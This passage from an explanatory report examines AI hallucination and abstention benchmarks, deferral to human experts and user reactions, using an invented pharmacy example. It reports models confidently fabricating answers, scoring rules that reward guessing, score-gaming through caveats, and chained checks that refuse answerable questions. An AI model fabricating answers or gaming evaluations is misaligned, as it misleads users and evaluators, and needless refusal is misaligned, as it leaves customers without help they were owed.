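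More computation did not help on BullshitBench, a set of 100 questions that sound plausible but make no sense, such as how switching from tabs to spaces in a company's code will affect customer retention. GPT-5.5 clearly objected to about 45% of them and GPT-5.5 Pro, which spends more computation on each answer, to about 35%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* (2026). Peter Gostev of Arena.ai, a company that ranks models, suggests that reasoning models often spend the extra time justifying the nonsense, and that later training matters more than computation once a model is large enough.

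Web search has a clearer benefit, but errors remain. HalluHard, a benchmark from researchers in Switzerland and Germany, starts with 950 questions about law, research, medicine and programming, and follows each with two more from a simulated user. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, Claude Opus 4.5 gave incorrect information in about 60% of cases without web search and 30% with it. On research questions, search reduced references to nonexistent sources from 38.6% to 7%, and claims that the cited source didn't support from 83.9% to 29.5%.

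Jung and Gonen also noticed that commercial chatbots with web search often decline questions about invented concepts, probably because the search finds nothing. Xie and colleagues found that search made models slightly less likely to decline on average, but their questions were about real subjects, for which a search usually returns something. The pharmacy's gelatin question is like theirs, since a search would find plenty about gelatin capsules.

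### Agents that can give up

An agent carries out a task in many steps instead of writing one reply, so it needs a way to stop when it can't finish. Artificial Analysis provides one in AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of simulated office projects. The agent can abandon a task and give a reason, but its instructions allow this only when the task is impossible, for instance because a necessary file is missing, and not just because it is difficult. An agent that doubts its work is therefore supposed to submit it anyway, though it can list its assumptions.

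Scoring rules affect whether stopping makes sense. AutomationBench-AA gives an agent credit for each part of an office task that it completes, but no credit if it breaks a rule. Suppose an agent has completed 60% of a task without breaking a rule. If it stops, it scores 60%. Assuming it would complete the rest, continuing raises its expected score only if its chance of breaking a rule is below 40%. An agent that has completed nothing has no credit to lose, so under this scoring it should always try.

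Artificial Analysis's version of Harvey LAB, a legal benchmark, has a similar gap. A document scores zero if it contains a serious hallucination, but it also scores zero if it leaves out a required fact. An agent that lacks the fact might as well invent it, because the guess could be right. To reward declining, the test would have to score a document with a false statement lower than an incomplete one.

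### Why the rankings disagree

Results from two related Meta models illustrate how much the test matters. On PhantomBench, Llama 3.1 8B gave unfounded answers about invented concepts only 7.3% of the time. Llama 3 8B, its predecessor, declined only 3.5% of the questions about a single invented person, work or record on Know2Guess. The newer model may be better, but PhantomBench also allows free-form replies, while Know2Guess requires a four-line form. When Meng and colleagues shortened their instructions, Llama 3 8B declined 72.8% of all the unanswerable questions, up from 11.3%, and its accuracy on answerable ones fell from 41.4% to 37.5%.

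The term "hallucination rate" adds to the confusion because it has several definitions. If a model answers 68 questions correctly and 22 wrongly, and declines 10, its rate is 69% by Artificial Analysis's definition, which divides wrong answers by wrong answers and declined questions combined. Meng and colleagues divide wrong answers by all answers given, which gives 24%. Dividing by all questions gives 22%. PhantomBench's rate covers only questions about things that don't exist, so it isn't comparable with any of these.

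Benchmarks also differ in how they grade hedged answers. In one example from AA-Omniscience's grading instructions, a model says it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is correct, yet the reply counts as not attempted and earns nothing. PhantomBench counts a model as declining when it says that an invented festival has no recorded date, even though the model has accepted that the festival exists. A developer could improve some scores just by training a model to add a caveat before each guess.

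Automated judges introduce further errors. AbstentionBench's judge was right 88% of the time. If it were equally likely to err in both directions, a model that declined 90% of the time would appear to decline about 80%, and one that declined 10% would appear to decline about 20%. The gap would shrink from 80 points to about 61, so small differences between models could easily disappear.

A judge's instructions can also be inconsistent. In the 2025 AA-Omniscience instructions, "100.2 million" is correct when the reference is "100 million", but "28.1 million" is only partially correct when the reference is 28 million. This inconsistency probably affects few questions, and neither grade incurs the penalty for a wrong answer.

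Training on published questions could distort rankings too, but AA-Omniscience shows little sign of it. When Artificial Analysis launched version 1.1, it compared the net scores of 86 models on public and private questions and found an average difference of 0.2 points.

### The developers' own measurements

Developers also publish their own results, which outsiders often can't reproduce. According to Tom's Hardware, Google claims that Gemini 4 Carbon reduces unsupported claims by twice as much as Gemini 4 Argon, released two weeks earlier, and that Carbon will leave an action undone rather than invent a result. The first claim has little practical meaning without the original rates, because it would be true whether Argon and Carbon cut unsupported claims by 5% and 10% or by 40% and 80%.

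Google's model card and safety report for Argon also present fewer hallucinations as an improvement. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi accepts that hallucinations are down but criticises the report for changing which older models it compares Argon with, so that Argon always comes out ahead. He also found many of the scores impossible to interpret.

Independent results support part of Google's account. Argon had the lowest hallucination rate on version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, at 4%. Its net score was no higher than 46, which the formula implies means it answered at most about 49% of the questions correctly. Argon rarely gives wrong answers, but it also answers fewer questions correctly than Carbon does.

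### Progress since 2025

Version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience has 3,000 questions and leaves out questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it than on the original. Comparisons over time therefore have to use version 1 scores. The best net score on version 1 was 4.8 in late 2025. It rose to 33 when Artificial Analysis tested Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and to 44 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

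The table shows knowledge and restraint separately for four models on version 1. The figures for GPT-5.5 come from Money.it's *Il modello più costoso del mondo è anche il più allucinato*, and values that the sources don't give directly are calculated with the formula.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 31% | 49% | 4.8 |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 |
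| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 86% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 73% | 43 |

GPT-5.5 answered 37% of all questions wrongly, down from 49% for GPT-5, because it could answer more of them correctly. It was no more likely to decline when it couldn't. Claude Fable 5.1 also made fewer errors than Claude Opus 4.1, despite guessing on a larger share of the questions it couldn't answer. The questions that newer models still can't answer are harder, which could make it more difficult for a model to detect that it can't answer them.

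GPT-6 Astra also seems to show more restraint than GPT-5.5. Its accuracy was not among the three highest, the lowest of which was 65%, so its net score of 44 implies a hallucination rate of at most about 64%, well below GPT-5.5's 86%. Carbon's results on version 1.1 show that a model can now have broad knowledge and still decline often.

The evidence of progress is weaker for nonsense questions and false premises. On BullshitBench, GPT-5.5 objected about as often as GPT-5.4. The published comparisons in AbstentionBench, PhantomBench and Know2Guess don't include Carbon, Fable 5.1 or Astra, so a pharmacy considering one of these models would have to test it on questions such as those about the syrup without a weight and the medicine that doesn't belong in the fridge.

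## What does declining cost, and what should happen to the declined question?

The pharmacy will probably add several checks to whichever model it chooses, and each check will sometimes stop a question the assistant could have answered. The customer then has to look elsewhere or go without an answer, unless the pharmacy passes the question to someone who can help.

### Four checks in a row

The pharmacy can run its checks in sequence and show the customer an answer only if the question passes them all. The leaflets contain answers to 800 of the 1,000 questions in the earlier example. Suppose each check wrongly stops 5% of the answerable questions that reach it.

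| Check | Reason for stopping a question | Answerable questions left, of 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The subject isn't on the pharmacy's list | 760 |
| Evidence | The leaflets don't seem to contain the answer | 722 |
| Source conflict | Two leaflets seem to disagree | 686 |
| Self-consistency | Repeated answers agree less than the threshold requires | 652 |

Only 0.95⁴, or 81.5%, of the answerable questions pass all four checks, so the assistant turns away 148 customers it could have helped. Keeping 95% of these questions would require each check to wrongly stop no more than about 1.3%.

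If the assistant would have answered all 148 declined questions correctly, the chain loses 148 points. With a penalty of 3 points per error, it has to prevent 50 wrong answers to offset this loss. With a penalty of 99 points, which suits questions about a child's dose, it has to prevent only two. This is another reason to keep the full set of checks for doses.

The 81.5% figure assumes that the checks err independently, but all four may wrongly stop a question that is full of spelling mistakes. More customers' questions get through when the wrongful stops overlap. If all four checks wrongly stopped the same 5% of the original 800 questions, 760 would get through, compared with only 640 if each stopped a different 5%.

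A second check helps less if it misses the same questions as the first. Suppose the evidence check misses 10% of the questions that the leaflets can't answer, and the self-consistency check misses 30%. If these misses are independent, 3% of the questions get past both. But both checks can fail for the same reason. If another medicine's leaflet says that its gelatin comes from pigs, the evidence check could mistake that sentence for an answer about Pelzanol, and the model could repeat "pigs" in every run. If the self-consistency check misses everything that the evidence check misses, 10% get through and the second check adds nothing. Testing each check separately won't reveal this, so the pharmacy has to run the whole chain on one set of labelled questions.

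### An instruction and a gate

Hintsanen (2026) tested a small chain of this kind in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*. It combines an instruction to abstain when evidence is insufficient with a gate that scores the answer from outside the model. The gate uses three numbers between 0 and 1:

- *A* is the share of three repeated answers that agree with the majority.
- *P* is the overlap between the answers to the original question and to a paraphrase.
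- *C* is the share of the answer's content words that appear in the documents.

The gate blocks the answer if 1 − (*A* + *P* + *C*)/3 is above 0.55. In the composite version, the system declines if the model declines or the gate blocks the answer.

The main test had only 50 questions, ten each of five kinds: answerable, unanswerable, with conflicting sources, with related documents that lacked the answer, and with pressure to answer confidently. The table shows the share of questions each system handled correctly, by answering or by declining.

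| Model | No safeguard | Instruction | Gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 98% | 80% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 70% | 98% | 82% | 98% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50% | 94% | 76% | 96% |

Most of the reduction in hallucinations came from a plain instruction. The instruction alone eliminated them for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and adding the gate improved GPT-3.5 Turbo's total by one question. The table doesn't support Hintsanen's conclusion that near-zero hallucination required both mechanisms.

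With the instruction, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each declined one of the ten answerable questions, and the composite had the same loss as a result. With only ten questions, the true rate of such refusals could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to above 40%.

The gate also illustrates correlated misses. With each of the two GPT-4o models, the gate used alone let through seven of the ten questions with conflicting sources. Each model had picked one source and kept to it, so its answers agreed, stayed the same under paraphrase and used words from the documents. Even the lowest values that Hintsanen reports for these cases, 0.67, 0.46 and 0.26, give a score of 0.54, just inside the limit.

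The gate was more useful in a further test of 100 questions without any documents, where GPT-3.5 Turbo declined 62 with the instruction alone and all 100 with the gate. But this test counted every answer as a failure, including true ones, so a system that declined everything would have scored perfectly. The gate also takes a lot of compute, since Hintsanen puts the composite at about 22 model calls per question. All three models are several generations old, and newer ones may follow the instruction even better.

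### Passing the question to a person

When the assistant declines a question about a dose, the pharmacy can send it to a pharmacist instead of leaving the customer to call. Handing a case to a person is called deferral. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed training models to defer. The usual approach to rejection assigns the same fixed loss to every declined case, while learning to defer uses the loss expected from the person who takes over.

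They give the example of a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but is poor at recognising the unpigmented kind. It would normally pass those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at them, patients are better off with the model's uncertain prediction. In simulations with accurate, biased and inconsistent decision-makers, learning to defer made the combined system more accurate, fairer or both. The data were partly synthetic, so this is weak evidence about real doctors.

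Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that if all errors count equally, the best system defers whenever the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right about the case. Their framework can also include a cost for asking. In the points used for the pharmacy, let *q* be the pharmacist's chance of being right and *d* the points lost by asking. Answering then beats deferring when

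*p* > *q* − *d*/(1 + *L*).

The table applies this to invented figures for two kinds of question.

| Question | Error penalty *L* | Pharmacist's accuracy *q* | Cost of asking *d* | Answer if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child's dose, quiet day | 99 | 0.999 | 0.1 | 0.998 |
| Child's dose, busy day | 99 | 0.999 | 0.8 | 0.991 |
| Year of launch, quiet day | 1 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| Year of launch, busy day | 1 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.55 |

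When the pharmacist is busy, the assistant has good reason to answer more questions about launch dates, but it should handle questions about doses almost as usual.

Madras and colleagues assume that someone must eventually decide every case. That is true of a suspected melanoma, but a customer's question can go unanswered. If a stand-in pharmacist were right about doses only 98% of the time, deferring would score about −1 even with no penalty for asking, which is worse than telling the customer that nobody there can answer safely.

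Mozannar and Sontag's training method adds "defer" to the labels a classifier can choose. Training rewards the correct label on every example, and also rewards "defer" on examples the expert got right. This lets the model specialise. In their illustration, a simple classifier faces two groups of cases, and the expert is perfect on the larger one. A classifier trained alone tries to fit both groups and probably classifies neither well, whereas one trained alongside the expert can defer on the larger group and concentrate on the smaller one. A pharmacy that rents a commercial model probably can't retrain it this way, but it can record how often the assistant and the pharmacist are right about each kind of question.

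CoDoC, a system from Google DeepMind and Google Research, works in much the same way, without changing the underlying model. It learns from a few hundred past cases, each with the AI's confidence that disease is present, the clinician's opinion and the confirmed diagnosis (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023, *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*). It then finds the confidence scores at which the AI has been more accurate than clinicians. Typically it accepts the AI's reading when the score is very low or very high, and defers to the clinician in between.

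On a set of British mammograms, CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% compared with commonly used clinical workflows, without missing any true positives. In simulations, clinicians using it had to read two thirds fewer cases. Deferral can therefore save work as well as create it, because the AI handles the clear cases. But the researchers used only historical data and call the work "purely theoretical". Clinicians might read difficult images differently if they received only those, instead of the mixed caseload in the records.

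Later mammography research doesn't answer that question. *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of AI-Assisted Mammography and the Systemic Immune-Inflammation Index* notes a growing number of prospective studies, which follow patients forward in time. It also cites six reader studies in which AI alone reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.81 for radiologists, but a comparison of overall accuracy can't show whether a system hands over the right cases.

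### A queue for the pharmacist

Suppose the assistant sends the pharmacist 100 questions a day and she can answer 80. After five days, 100 customers are waiting. A fixed threshold can't prevent this, because it doesn't change as the queue grows.

Facebook reported about 60 billion posts a month in 2023 and had about 15,000 reviewers, or 4 million posts a month for each. Platforms commonly send a post for review when its estimated harm falls between two fixed limits. In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) instead send a post only if the expected loss from leaving the decision to the AI is larger than the delay that one more post would cause, which they estimate from the number of similar posts already waiting. In their simulations, this did substantially better than rules that ignored the queue.

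They also point out that a reviewer's time is sometimes better spent on posts that aren't borderline. A type of post that is harmless on average may include a few very harmful examples that a person can pick out. In the pharmacy, a question about an interaction may deserve the pharmacist's attention before one about a launch date, even if the assistant is more confident about the interaction.

Deferral also limits what the system can learn. Reviewers label only the posts they receive, so the system gets no corrections on those it handles alone. If the pharmacy recalibrated its assistant using only the questions the pharmacist had answered, it would miss the assistant's confident errors. To find them, the pharmacist would also have to check a random sample of the assistant's own answers.

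Some questions should go to someone else. *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts* (2021) trains a system to choose among several people with different knowledge and biases, and reports better accuracy and fairness on content moderation data. The pharmacy could use simple rules to send the gelatin question to the manufacturer and questions about interactions to the pharmacist.

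### Unequal effects on different groups

Declining uncertain cases usually raises average accuracy, but accuracy for some groups may rise only slightly or fall. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested this on five image and text datasets. On MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, answering only half the questions instead of all of them raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the group with the worst results and from 77% to 95% for the next worst. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, accuracy for the worst group fell as the model declined more often.

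The cause is confident error. Models often learn a shortcut that works for most people but fails for a minority. For example, chest tubes are a common treatment for fluid around the lung, so a model that reads X-rays may learn to look for the tube. It then misses patients with fluid but no tube, who are the most likely to need treatment. A confidence threshold keeps these errors because the model is confident about them, while removing less confident answers, many of which are correct in the affected group.

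An invented example shows how the average can hide this. Most of the pharmacy's customers use local brand names, but some use a medicine's foreign name, which belongs to a different drug locally. When they do, the assistant confidently answers about the wrong drug. Suppose each group asks 100 questions.

| | Local names | Foreign names | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 70 | 30 | 100 |
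| Confident and wrong | 2 | 20 | 22 |
| Unsure and right | 18 | 35 | 53 |
| Unsure and wrong | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Accuracy if it answers everything | 88% | 65% | 76.5% |
| Accuracy if it declines when unsure | 97% | 60% | 82% |

Declining raises overall accuracy by more than 5 points, but customers who use foreign names get fewer answers and a larger share of wrong ones.

A stricter threshold won't fix this, because the wrong answers aren't the ones the model is uncertain about. Jones and colleagues found that declining did improve results for every group when models were trained to be similarly accurate across groups. That training requires group labels, which builders often lack. The experiments used classifiers for images and short texts, so the size of the effect in chat assistants is uncertain. The pharmacy can at least measure accuracy and coverage separately for groups it has reason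 to worry about.

Deferral can reduce or widen these gaps, depending on who takes over. Madras and colleagues note that if a doctor is biased against a group, a less biased model should defer that group's cases less often.

### How users respond

Declining a question can leave users less satisfied than a false answer would. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people 18 questions each, with prepared AI replies. Depending on the group, none, two or four of the replies were refusals. Half of the rest were true and half were invented. Participants rated the invented answers as less accurate than the true ones, but found them more satisfying than refusals.

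When refusals were rare, giving a reason, such as having found conflicting information, raised satisfaction with refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When four of the 18 replies were refusals, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could be due to chance.

When a system sometimes refused to answer, participants didn't consider its other answers more accurate. In this experiment they were right, since half the definite answers were false in every group. People might still come to trust a system whose refusals actually made its other answers more reliable. But the ratings are a warning to developers who train models on user satisfaction, because training on ratings like these would reward a confident made-up answer over an honest decline.

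Satisfaction is also a poor measure of benefit. In an earlier study that Nahar and colleagues describe, an AI persona invented answers to 52% of unanswerable questions, and users accepted the false answer in more than half of those cases.

An experiment on financial decisions found that declining to advise had a benefit for some users. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 455 people who each made eight decisions with an AI adviser. The AI advised one group on every decision, but showed the other group "No advice available" on two of the middle ones, after instructions explaining that it would advise when its input was likely to help. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, where the researchers counted how often people switched to the recommended option.

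Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest, acceptance rose from 38.2% with constant advice to 53.3% with selective advice. Among the others, it fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, a drop that could be due to chance. The researchers attribute the rise among confident users to a lighter mental burden, since these users had fewer recommendations to weigh against their own judgement.

Another possible explanation is that confident users started to ignore the constant adviser because some of its advice was unhelpful, not because there was too much of it. On the two tasks where the selective adviser stayed silent, the constant adviser recommended a different good option even to people who had already chosen well. Accepting advice doesn't always improve a decision, because advice on the last two tasks could also lead someone to swap one good option for another. The researchers report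 some evidence that confident users made better decisions, but describe it as exploratory.

Instead of declining, a system can answer and express doubt, though a strong hedge can have almost the same effect as declining. Nahar and colleagues report that in a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's confidence in a language model and their reliance on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers introduced by "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% of those with "I'm completely sure it's".

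This protects users only if the wording matches the model's accuracy. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) describes earlier findings that models writing in English are less accurate when they use expressions of certainty. Showing more detail about uncertainty can also backfire. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), showing uncertainty for individual tokens made people agree with the AI more often but didn't help them find its errors. Showing uncertainty for the relations within an answer led people to open fewer links and run fewer web searches.

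### Is a declining system still useful?

A customer who receives "I don't know" has spent time typing a question and still has to ring the pharmacist. If each call takes four minutes, the 148 answerable questions that the chain stops create about ten hours of calls. *Learning from AVA* (2026) quotes a user of AVA, a research assistant that answers from a curated collection, who said that after repeated declines they would "just go and use Google". If the pharmacy's customers did the same, they could still get wrong answers, and the pharmacy wouldn't know.

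The comparison depends on what customers would otherwise do. If all 800 had called the pharmacist, the calls would have taken about 53 hours, so an assistant that answers 652 of their questions correctly still saves most of that work. If they would have used a general chatbot that answers nearly as well, the extra declines are harder to justify.

The pharmacy can also make each decline more useful. Explaining why the assistant declined has the most direct support, from the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, though only when declines are rare. Another AVA user found even "I don't know" very useful. A third wanted to be told where else to look, and suggested replacing "I don't know about this" with "I am still learning about this". That wording would mislead a customer who asked about gelatin, because it implies that the assistant will have the answer later.

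The case for clarifying questions and partial answers rests more on reasoning than on experiments. Nahar and colleagues and Wolczynski and colleagues tested complete refusals and silence, so their results may overstate how much a more helpful decline would dissatisfy users. Suppose 100 parents ask about the syrup without giving a weight. If the assistant simply declines, it calculates no doses. If it asks for the weight and 70 parents reply, it can calculate doses for those 70, and the other 30 lose only the time it takes to read the question.

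The penalty rule supports partial answers when the parts of a question differ in difficulty. Suppose a customer asks where to store Pelzanol and whether it works better after a meal. The assistant has a 99.5% chance of being right about storage and a 60% chance of being right about the meal, and each error loses 9 points. The expected score is −2.05 for answering both parts, 0 for declining both, and 0.95 for answering only the storage part.

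This arithmetic works only if the parts of the question are separate, and often they aren't. If a customer asks for her dose of Pelzanol and mentions that she also takes Ostrivane, an assistant that gives only the dose may seem to approve the combination. The assistant should give the warning about the two leaflets as its partial answer and leave the dose to the pharmacist.
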